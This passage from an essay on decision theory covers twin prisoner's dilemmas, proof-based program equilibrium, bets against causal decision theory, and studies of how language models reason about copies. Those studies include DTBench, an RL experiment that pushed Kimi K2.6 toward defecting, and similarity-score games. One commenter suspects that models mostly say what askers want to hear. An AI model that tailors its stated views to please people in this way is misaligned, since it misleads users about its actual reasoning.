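| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In effect, each player can give up one point to give the other player two. A follower of CDT holds the copy's choice fixed. Defecting leaves her one point better off whatever the copy does, so she defects. Her copy does the same, and both get nothing. A follower of EDT expects the copy to choose as she does. Cooperating is then evidence that she will get one point, and defecting is evidence that she will get none, so she cooperates.

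The argument for cooperating is older than the dispute between these theories. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quotes a later version by Howard, which compares the players to two good students who must reach the same answer because they are doing the same sum. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

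The game is also a Newcomb's problem with small stakes. The copy's cooperation is worth 2 points to the agent, like the contents of the opaque box, and defecting adds 1 point, like the visible money. If the two players make the same choice with probability *m*, then under EDT the expected value of cooperating is *m* − (1 − *m*) = 2*m* − 1 and that of defecting is 2(1 − *m*), so cooperating is better when *m* is above 0.75. Neal compares the prisoner's dilemma to his impersonal Newcomb problem, in which one forecast covers a whole town, and concludes that CDT is right to recommend defecting.

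### Copies that choose at random

Two exact copies of a language model can make different choices when given the same prompt, because a model usually draws each piece of text at random from probabilities it has calculated. Both copies have the same probability of cooperating, *c*, but they draw independently.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, works out what EDT recommends to such a model. If the model knows *c* exactly, perhaps from experiments on itself, its own draw is no evidence about the other copy's draw, and EDT recommends defecting. If it knows only that *c* is either 0 or 1, it can infer that the two choices match, and EDT recommends cooperating.

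Suppose instead that the model thinks every value of *c* equally likely. Cooperating then raises its estimate of *c* to two thirds, and defecting lowers it to one third. Cooperating is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, while defecting is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so EDT recommends defecting. The evidential case for cooperating depends on how little the agent knows about itself, as with the tickle defence in Newcomb's problem.

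The calculation is different for someone choosing a policy for both copies. On average, each copy gets

*c*² × 1 + *c*(1 − *c*) × (−1) + (1 − *c*)*c* × 2 = *c*

points, so the best policy is to cooperate for certain. A follower of UDT therefore cooperates however well she knows her own tendencies.

### When do two processes run the same program?

A follower of FDT cooperates with a copy because both compute the same function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about when two physical processes compute the same function. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means in the foreign country, not on anything in the machines themselves. If it marks negative numbers, as usual, the foreign calculator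 works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If it marks positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation.

Some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm if we interpret the parts of that process freely enough. A follower of FDT would then have to suppose that the economy changes along with her choice.

MacAskill also worries about a sudden switch in FDT's recommendations. An agent following FDT ignores correlations like the one between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem, but takes account of a predictor that runs the agent's algorithm. A long series of Newcomb problems, each only slightly different from the last, could begin with a simple physical process that causes both one-boxing and a full box, and end with a complete simulation of the agent. Somewhere along it, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation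 from two-boxing to one-boxing, which MacAskill finds implausible. He adds that most predictors would be near the simple end. For example, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, in which case FDT seems to recommend two-boxing.

Stuart Armstrong replied in July 2026 that an agent doesn't need a theory of what a process really computes. He counts two processes as equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives the other. The two calculators are equivalent because adding or removing a minus sign turns one's answers into the other's. The relabelling can also ignore detail. Two copies may word their reasoning differently, but in the prisoner's dilemma the agent only needs to know that both will cooperate or both will defect.

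An agent following Armstrong's rule acts on an equivalence only if it can establish that the equivalence holds and can gain by using it. Otherwise it follows CDT. The rule therefore doesn't require a person to act as if their decisions were equivalent to the economy, since nobody has found a match between the two that the person could use. The labels still matter for the choice. For example, a machine that always does the opposite of the agent is equivalent to it under a relabelling, but against that machine the agent gets −1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting.

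Armstrong accepts that the advice switches and thinks it can switch more than once. An agent can't change its nationality by choosing differently, so it should take both boxes if the predictor uses nationality. The agent should usually still take both if the predictor is a person with good but limited intuition. If the predictor simulates the agent in full, the agent should take one box. But if the agent can tell whether it is inside the simulation, it should take one box there and both boxes in reality. On this view, the advice changes wherever a usable equivalence appears or disappears, so the changes aren't arbitrary.

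This makes the right choice depend partly on how good the agent is at finding equivalences, which Armstrong accepts. It is less persuasive to a causal decision theorist, who can agree that her copy's choice will match hers and still hold the copy's choice fixed when she compares her options. Supposing that both choices would change together still requires the kind of counterfactual that FDT leaves undefined.

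### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied a version of the dilemma in which the players can check how alike they are. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term, although Howard and McAfee had already described the simplest example.

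That example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 1 point each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who submits one gets at most 0, which makes the pair of CliqueBots an equilibrium. But this equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the programs no longer cooperate if one player adds a comment to the code, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

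A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation has to contain another, and neither program ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this by using proofs. Their FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Löb's theorem, which led the five-and-ten program to take the smaller bill, implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other rather than both failing to find a proof and defecting. Let S be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

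1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so S is true.
3. Therefore, if there is a proof of S, then S is true. Arithmetic can prove this much from FairBot's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of S.
5. Each FairBot finds it, and they cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out to show that the pair is also an equilibrium, which depends on what happens when a player submits a different program. If arithmetic is sound, nobody can prove that a program cooperates when it defects. FairBot therefore defects against any program that defects against it, and its opponent gets 0 instead of 1.

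The two FairBots don't need identical code. They can be written in different programming languages and search for proofs in different formal systems, provided the systems have enough in common. A real program has to stop searching eventually, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if the limit on proof length is high enough.

FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could gain a point by defecting. PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this second proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The assumption is necessary because FairBot defects against a program that always defects only when there is no proof that the program cooperates, and the absence of such a proof cannot be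 proved in Peano arithmetic alone. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues also looked for a best program of this type, but found several obstacles to defining one.

These results are consistent with CDT, because submitting FairBot causes the other program to cooperate, just as signing a one-boxing contract before the forecast causes Newcomb's predictor to fill the box. The results show how selfish players can secure cooperation if they choose their programs first and the programs can read each other's code. The original disagreement remains for an agent that is already running and cannot show its code to its copy.

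### Language models in Newcomb's problem

Language models can encounter copies of themselves in practice, since a company can run many instances of the same model at once and have them work together or negotiate. Several people have therefore tested how models reason about copies and predictors.

The simplest tests put a classic problem to a model in conversation. Early in 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* asked seven models for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. Four were American (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). All seven took one box. Six said they would smoke, although Kimi was not very confident, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer to the smoking problem. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, but so does EDT if one accepts the tickle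 defence.

The models were then asked whether they would change their answers if the opaque box could hold only $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. At these stakes switching can be correct even for a one-boxer, although the post treats it as a sign that a model was not reasoning from principle. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box yields about $991 on average and taking both yields about $1,010. One-boxing is better only if the accuracy is above 99.95%. DeepSeek and Grok both made this calculation, but Grok still took one box, even though EDT, CDT and FDT would all recommend taking both.

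These were single conversations, and the word "personal" may have influenced the answers. The models may also have been repeating opinions that are common in their training text. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an earlier post that also found unanimous one-boxing, warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. The post also reports a pilot test in which models were less willing to cooperate with a twin than to take one box, and raises the question of whether their reasoning was shallow. The difference is not necessarily inconsistent, because with the payoffs in the table above, EDT recommends cooperating only if the chance of matching is above 75%, while in the standard Newcomb's problem it recommends one-boxing if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

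### DTBench

DTBench, the Decision Theory Benchmark, is a more systematic test. It originated in a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released in 2024. According to Epoch AI, it contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision is informative about what similar agents do. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model can reason about the situation, for example by working out what a given theory recommends. The other 130 have no agreed answers and measure a model's attitudes, such as whether it would recommend one-boxing.

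Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and another specialist, Emery Cooper, checked every answer. Random guessing would score 40% on the questions with correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right, so this part of the benchmark can do little more to distinguish the best models.

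More capable models also tend to favour EDT over CDT. Oesterheld and colleagues found this with their benchmark in 2024, and Anthropic found the same pattern when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Oesterheld's group has since measured a correlation between capability and preference for EDT of 0.97 among Anthropic's models and about 0.8 among models from all companies.

Nobody knows why more capable models tend to prefer EDT. They might be better at working out what EDT recommends, and so better at acting on a preference that weaker models share. But in the benchmark's results, general capability still predicted a preference for EDT among models that understood a particular scenario equally well. Companies may have trained newer models on more text by people who favour one-boxing, or better reasoning may lead to one-boxing because one-boxing is correct. We can't tell from the correlation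 alone which explanation is right.

The trend described as "favouring EDT" could equally be towards FDT, because the two theories give the same answer on nearly all the attitude questions. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 answers that it does not endorse EDT when asked directly. But it doesn't consistently follow FDT either. In comments on the review, one of the benchmark's makers listed 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT, and she thought FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of them.

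Some attitude questions also measure other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program Alice has written will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as siding with CDT. But someone who rejects CDT might also answer no because they think the assistant has no duty to raise the matter.

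### Training a model against its own answers

If training can change a model's attitudes by accident, it might push a model towards CDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an attempt to produce this effect in Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The experimenters used reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to give answers like those that earned a high reward.

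At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The experimenters scored each answer by the points it would earn, on average, against the other 15. They then reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average.

Suppose that 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, for an average score of (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. Each defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, for an average of 24/15 = 1.6. Cooperators score below the group's average of 0.75 and defectors score above it, so training makes defecting more likely. With these payoffs, a defecting answer beats a cooperating one by about 1.13 points however many of the others cooperate. If all 16 cooperate, every score equals the average and the update is zero, even though the group has earned the most that two copies can earn when they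 always make the same choice.

One reader asked whether subtracting the average was to blame. The experimenters replied that rewarding the raw scores would push the model in the same direction on average, only with more noise, because defecting answers would still score higher. Standard methods of this kind improve each answer as if the other copies' answers were fixed, which is how CDT compares acts. (A later section describes what theorists have proved about such learners.)

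As Kimi learned to defect, its average reward therefore fell. Another reader took this as proof that the training method was broken. The experimenters replied that the trained model would still do better than the original against any fixed opponent. They added that a company wanting its models to cooperate could instead reward the copies for their combined score.

None of the 32 prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate", "defect" or "twin". In one, two market stallholders each decide whether to hold or slash their prices. In another, the model writes a haiku, and its payoff depends on whether the two copies' haikus mention a river. Training ran for 70 steps and used about 36,000 answers. In its sample answers to the market prompt at steps 1 and 35, Kimi reasoned that an identical copy would make the same choice, and held its price. By step 70 it reasoned that slashing was better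 whatever the other stallholder did, and that the copy would reach the same conclusion.

The change extended to Kimi's views on decision theory. In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name CDT when asked for the correct theory. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT all 100 times they were asked. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved predictors, 8 involved several parties, 3 involved the stag hunt (a different cooperation game), and 3 were abstract.

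A model that learns to defect has not necessarily learned CDT. As the calculation with unknown *c* shows, EDT can also recommend defecting against a copy that draws its answer separately. Some of the prompts also paid 10 points instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator. Two copies that each cooperate with probability *c* then earn an average of 9*c* − 8*c*² points each. This average peaks at about 2.5 when *c* is about 0.56, compared with 1 if both always cooperate. On those prompts, even a follower of UDT would want both copies to defect nearly half the time. One commenter, who generally prefers FDT, thought it probably recommended defecting in this experiment, and suggested that Kimi had moved towards CDT because people associate that theory with defecting.

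The new opinions also depended on the wording of the question. Kimi agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational 0 times in 20 attempts before training, and 18 times after. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, where many people favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, Kimi never said yes, before or after training. Another commenter doubted that a model has a single preference to discover, and suspected that models mostly say what they think the person asking wants to hear.

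The experimenters set up the experiment to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't claim to know how large it would be in ordinary training. Companies are unlikely to train models on undisguised prisoner's dilemmas, and may reward groups of agents jointly. The pressure towards CDT might be weaker in more varied tasks, and later training might reverse its effect. On the other hand, companies may train their models on far more interactions between agents than this experiment used. So far, stronger models have favoured CDT less.

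### Telling models how similar they are

A model's stated opinions may not reliably predict what it does in a game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) observed models' choices. They told each model that it was playing another agent and how similar the two were, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They tested nine models in the prisoner's dilemma and a smaller group in four other games, sampling each decision ten times.

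When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt included a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.6 (without the training described above). GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

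In their reasoning, the models mostly aimed to maximise their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players. As the score rose, they used superrational arguments more often, in up to 96% of the reasoning. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Most of these assumed that a player that didn't match them would defect. On that assumption, with the payoffs in the table above and a score of *b*, cooperating is worth *b* − (1 − *b*) = 2*b* − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so a model should cooperate when *b* is above 50%. If a player that doesn't match always does the opposite, the threshold is 75%.

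Kundu and colleagues formalize this reasoning as a similarity equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy, given that each other player would make the same change with probability *b*. When *b* is 0, this is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player considers changing alone, and when *b* is 1, the players choose the common strategy that is best for all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium when *b* is above one half. The definition describes the way many models reason, but a causal decision theorist would reject it as a standard of rational choice, because it lets a player treat the others' strategies as changing with her own.

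EDT does not explain all of the models' behaviour either. In another test, Kundu and colleagues attributed the score to one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, personality questions, die rolls and coin tosses. A match between random coin tosses is no evidence about how another player will choose, yet the source made little difference to most models. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when such a score reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Describing the same measure as a difference instead of a similarity made some models cooperate less. These models seem to have responded partly to the suggestion of similarity itself, not only to what it implied about the other player.

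Finally, the researchers measured how similar five of the models were, told them the scores, and had them play each other. When the scores came from agreement on moral or personality questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperating. They achieved almost none of it when the scores came from agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which the models often gave different answers. When the models instead read each other's exam answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they cooperated much more, because they rated one another as far more alike than their answers were. A model that overestimates its similarity to another player may cooperate with one like GPT-5.4 mini, which defected whatever the score, and get the worst payoff in the game.

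## Two bets against causal decision theory

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two followers of CDT earn nothing, but neither loses money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that a follower of CDT accepts, losing money he could have kept by declining.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both know her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer has no coin or other means of making his choice unpredictable.

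| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The box he buys contains $3 only if the seller made a mistake, so on average it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 and he loses 25 cents. Under EDT and FDT, he should therefore buy neither.

Under CDT, he values the boxes using the credences he has before he takes his own choice into account. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his credences that she predicted he would buy neither box, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, 50 cents more than its price, so under CDT he should buy it, even though once he has paid he will agree with the seller that it is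 probably empty.

A two-boxer who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 can say that she never had the chance to be rich. Elga's (2020) short play *Newcomb University* takes this defence to an extreme. Professor Causey keeps sticking his finger into electrical outlets that scan people's brains as they approach. If an outlet predicts that he will touch it, it shocks him when he does, and would give him a worse shock if he didn't. Causey gets hurt all day, but he can say that all his options led to a shock. The buyer can't use this defence, because refusing the boxes would have cost nothing.

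CDT's advice to the buyer also lacks the dominance argument that supports two-boxing, because each box loses the buyer $1 in one column of the table. A friend who could see inside the boxes would always recommend buying one, but the recommended box would depend on the prediction. One can therefore reject CDT's advice about this offer and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### A certain loss in two steps

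The buyer loses only on average, and the two sides disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

On Monday he knows that he will buy a box the next day, though he may not know which one. He evaluates that purchase as he would a stranger's, and expects to lose 25 cents on it. Under CDT, he should therefore pay the 20 cents, even though he would lose nothing by refusing both offers. A follower of EDT who knew that he would switch to CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the loss comes from following CDT on Tuesday.

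### What the buyer can say in his defence

The buyer might let his credences shift as he deliberates. Suppose that the seller errs only by predicting the wrong box, and let *c* be the buyer's credence that he will buy box 1. After subtracting the price, CDT values box 1 at $1.25 − $1.50*c* and box 2 at $1.50*c* − $0.25. If he is nearly sure of buying box 1, box 2 looks better, and if he is nearly sure of buying box 2, box 1 looks better. He settles at *c* = ½, where each box seems to be worth 50 cents after the price, so he still buys one. Leaning towards buying neither makes buying look better, because he becomes more confident that both boxes are full. None of his three options is ratifiable, meaning that none still looks best once he is sure of taking it.

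Another defence is that a true follower of CDT would be unpredictable. He would have to be completely unpredictable, because a seller who is right slightly more than half the time can profit by changing the prize. With 55% accuracy and a prize of $2.10 instead of $3, by CDT's calculation one of the boxes is worth at least 5 cents more than its price, but the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average. People are seldom that unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has read its code, she can predict its choice with certainty.

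If the buyer has a coin that the seller cannot predict, he can toss it to choose a box and gain 50 cents on average from a seller who has filled one of them. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin to taking the better box, and when the boxes are equally good it allows him to break the tie in a predictable way. A seller who can see him toss the coin can also empty both boxes when he does, so that he loses $1.

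He could follow the policy he would have committed to on Monday. This prevents the certain loss, because a policy of refusing both offers is 20 cents better than paying to cancel. It does not stop him from buying a box, because the seller has already made her prediction by Monday and buying one still looks profitable. The rule also makes trivial events matter. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have chosen at her first decision, having to decide about the peppermint makes her a one-boxer, because that decision came before the scan.

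A causal decision theorist may deny that losing money to a predictor is a sign of irrationality, since the seller has information that the buyer lacks. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that someone else could fill the boxes and give them to the seller unopened. The seller would then know no more than the buyer, who would still lose money. A better defence is that followers of other theories also pay to avoid their own later choices. A follower of EDT, for example, would pay for a blindfold before seeing the transparent boxes. But she pays to avoid an observation that would change her evidence, whereas the buyer learns nothing and loses no influence over anything between Monday and Tuesday. He evaluates the purchase differently only because it is a future act on Monday and a present one on Tuesday.

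The most promising repair gives the buyer a range of credences instead of a single set. On some of them box 1 is probably empty, and on others box 2 is. If he judges each option by the credences that are worst for it, buying either box has a negative value, so he buys neither. The same rule still recommends two-boxing, which is $1,000 better on every set of credences. But he has to give up the idea that a rational person who faces two complementary bets at these prices should accept at least one.

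### Betting on the past

The other challenge, from Arif Ahmed, does not involve a seller. In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at any one time determine everything that happens. The laws and the past therefore together serve as a perfect predictor.

In one of Ahmed's cases, which Kment presents with these payoffs, an agent is certain that determinism is true. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together guarantee that she will keep her arm down.

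| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | +$1 | −$10 |

If she holds P fixed, raising her arm is always $9 better, so CDT in its usual form tells her to raise it. But P is true exactly when she keeps her arm down, so she will lose $1 if she raises it and win $1 if she doesn't. Ahmed and Kment conclude that she should keep it down.

A committed two-boxer can resist this. Adding $10 to every payoff turns the case into Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where the opaque box holds $11 or nothing and the visible box holds $9. Someone who would take both boxes in that problem has a reason to raise her arm in this one.

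### Betting on the laws

Ahmed's second case is harder for a two-boxer to accept. An agent has 90% credence in D, a deterministic theory of physics. She wins $1 if she endorses D and it is true, or if she denies D and it is false. Surely she should endorse it.

Whether CDT agrees depends on how it treats counterfactuals. On David Lewis's account, if someone in a deterministic world had acted differently, the past would have been almost exactly the same, and a small miracle would have broken the laws just before the act. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to endorse D or deny it, whether or not D is true.

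| | Credence | Payoff if she endorsed D | Payoff if she denied D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and she will endorse it | 45% | $1 | $1 |
| D is true and she will deny it | 45% | $0 | $0 |
| D is false | 10% | $0 | $1 |

In the first row, denying D would win because denying it with the same past would have required a breach of D. In the second row, endorsing D would lose for the same reason. Endorsing is therefore worth 45 cents and denying 55 cents, so under the rule, she bets against a theory that she thinks is 90% likely to be true.

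The same trouble can arise outside bets. *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* describes a man, Frank, who would hate to have devoted his life to a mistake. If his life's work is a deterministic theory, the same rule can imply that he shouldn't give $1,000 to charity, even if he would like to, because the gift would have required a miracle that made his theory false. The philosopher Howard Sobel's version of CDT avoids this because it counts only what an act would cause and what is true regardless of the act, and Frank's gift would not cause his theory to be false.

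One could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, as Leong does when he constructs alternatives to an agent's actual choice. The past might differ only slightly. Endorsing D is then worth 90 cents and denying it 10 cents, which is the correct result.

### The same laws and a million dollars

Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021) combines the bet on D with a Newcomb problem. The agent endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. In the second problem she has the same credences and two acts, but the prizes are different. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand today. She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, and $1,000 for keeping her hand down.

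She cannot affect the state of the world in 1900, and keeping her hand down pays $1,000 more whether H is true or false, so a two-boxer should keep it down. But suppose she holds the laws fixed when she considers what would happen under each option. If she raised her hand, D would still be 90% likely, so H would be at least 90% likely and she could expect at least $900,000. If she kept it down, H could be true only if D was false, which is 10% likely, so she could expect at most $101,000. Holding the laws fixed led to the sensible bet on the laws, but here it leads her to raise her hand, which is the equivalent of taking one box.

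Elga proves that the conflict is general. It arises for every theory that evaluates an act by averaging over outcomes, using the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she performs the act. The argument can be put as follows:

1. To favour endorsing D, she must find D more likely, supposing she raises her hand, than she finds D's falsehood, supposing she keeps it down.
2. If she raises her hand and D is true, so is H. Supposing she raises it, H is therefore at least as likely as D.
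3. To favour keeping her hand down however small the $1,000 prize becomes, she must find H at least as likely supposing she keeps it down as supposing she raises it.
4. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, D is false. Supposing she keeps it down, D's falsehood is therefore at least as likely as H.
5. By steps 2 to 4, D's falsehood, supposing her hand stays down, is at least as likely as D, supposing it goes up. This contradicts step 1.

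The proof also applies to EDT, but EDT's followers simply reject two-boxing. Elga, who favours CDT, sees drawbacks in each way out. One could say that the agent does influence the laws, which is less strange if laws are only summaries of what happens. One could instead hold the laws fixed and take one box in this problem, on the grounds that hardly anyone cares about the state of the world in 1900. A third option is to keep both the past and the laws fixed by using impossible worlds, but this brings back the difficulties of the five-and-ten problem. Finally, one could hold the laws fixed in the first problem and the past in the second, but it is unclear what to do when one choice involves both.

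### Fusco's defence

Elga's proof assumes that the agent has the same credences in both problems. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts that the agent starts with the same credences but argues that they can differ by the time she acts, because different prizes lead her to expect herself to choose differently.

Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in nearby Secaucus if it expected her to go there. At first she is 75% confident she will stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. But if she gets on the bus, she becomes more confident that the money is in Secaucus. Going looks better once she is more than 40% sure she will go, and when she arrives she is glad she went.

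In the same way, an agent offered the bet on D can become confident that she will raise her hand, and therefore that H is true. When offered the million, she can become confident that she will keep her hand down and that H is false. The two verdicts are then based on different credences, and Elga's proof does not connect them.

If she faces both problems at once, the prizes are added together. Suppose that being right about D pays $2,000. Then keeping her hand down no longer dominates raising it, so a two-boxer has no special reason to keep it down, and Fusco allows her to raise it for the $2,000. If being right about D pays only $100, keeping her hand down is still better in every case.

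This defence requires giving up the idea that an agent's initial credences and the prizes always settle what she should do. The philosopher Brian Skyrms had held that a deliberating agent should move towards whichever act currently looks better, so the woman would stay in Hoboken. Fusco permits her either to stay or to go to Secaucus, because both choices are ratifiable.

The defence also leaves a problem within each bet. Suppose the agent has become sure that she will endorse D. She is still 90% confident of D, and is now at least 90% confident of H. To evaluate keeping her hand down, she would have to hold both credences fixed. But D and H cannot both be true if she keeps it down, so they cannot both be 90% likely on that supposition. She must let one credence change. If she lets her credence in D change, denying D looks at least as good as endorsing it. In the other problem, letting her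 credence in H change makes one-boxing look better. Fusco replies that an agent can often decide what to do without settling whether the past or the laws would have been different. This is true in New Jersey, even if the predictor uses a deterministic theory, because the prizes there depend only on the prediction. But in Elga's two problems, the prizes depend on the laws in one and on the past in the other.

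### Kment's revised theory

Kment holds fixed the facts that the decision does not causally affect, which include the past and the laws. If these facts rule out an act, there is no possible world in which the agent performs it and they all stay the same. Kment solves this problem by evaluating each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it. In the bet on the past, the agent evaluates raising her arm on the assumption that P is false, and keeping it down on the assumption that P is true, so she keeps it down.

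The resulting theory is a mixture of EDT and CDT:

value of *a* = *w* × EDT(*a*, if the act is predetermined) + (1 − *w*) × CDT(*a*, if it is not)

Here *w* is her credence that the unaffected facts predetermine her choice, given that they allow *a*. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, someone certain of determinism should take one box, and someone certain of indeterminism should take both.

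People who are unsure will nearly always take one box. Suppose an agent thinks she is equally likely to choose either act and has 1% credence that her choice is predetermined. Then *w* is about 0.5%, taking one box is worth about $502,500, and taking both is worth about $498,500. With the other figures fixed, taking both is better only if her credence in predetermination is below about 0.2%. Kment therefore gives up most of the two-boxing that CDT was meant to justify, and the general principle that one should choose a dominant act.

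The values the theory assigns to the agent's options can also jump suddenly. If she is sure that the past gives her choice a chance of 99.99% without settling it, and thinks the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If she becomes sure that the past settles her choice, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000 respectively. Kment answers that her credence about the box's contents, given that each act is possible, changes just as suddenly.

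Kment's theory can even recommend betting against a probable law. Suppose an agent has these credences about a deterministic law L:

- 60% that L is true and the past guarantees that she will deny it.
- 10% that L is true and the past guarantees that she will endorse it.
- 30% that L is false and nothing guarantees either act.

L is 70% likely to be true. But when she evaluates endorsing L, she sets aside the first possibility, so the probability that L is true falls to 10/40, or 25%. When she evaluates denying L, she sets aside the second possibility, so the probability that L is false rises to 30/90, or 33%. She should therefore deny L. Kment accepts this conclusion and argues that the bet on the past already shows that one shouldn't always bet on the more probable claim.

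Another repair, from James Joyce, has trouble with a different bet. Joyce has argued that an agent whose act is predetermined has no real choice, so she should consider only the possibility that her act is not predetermined. Kment tests this with a bet on determinism. Betting for it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise, while betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone who is nearly certain that determinism is true should bet against it to win the $1.

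Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson propose ignoring any outcome that an agent is certain an act could bring about only by breaking the laws. Their rule gives the sensible answer in the bet on the past. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it can support two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. Kment adds to the bet a coin tossed yesterday, with a 60% chance of tails. In this version, raising her arm wins the agent the bet if P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins if P is true and the coin landed tails. Sandgren and Williamson's rule has her raise her arm, because either act could win without breaking any law. Yet she wins 40% of the time if she raises it and 60% of the time if she keeps it down.

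### Fixed facts and fixed credences

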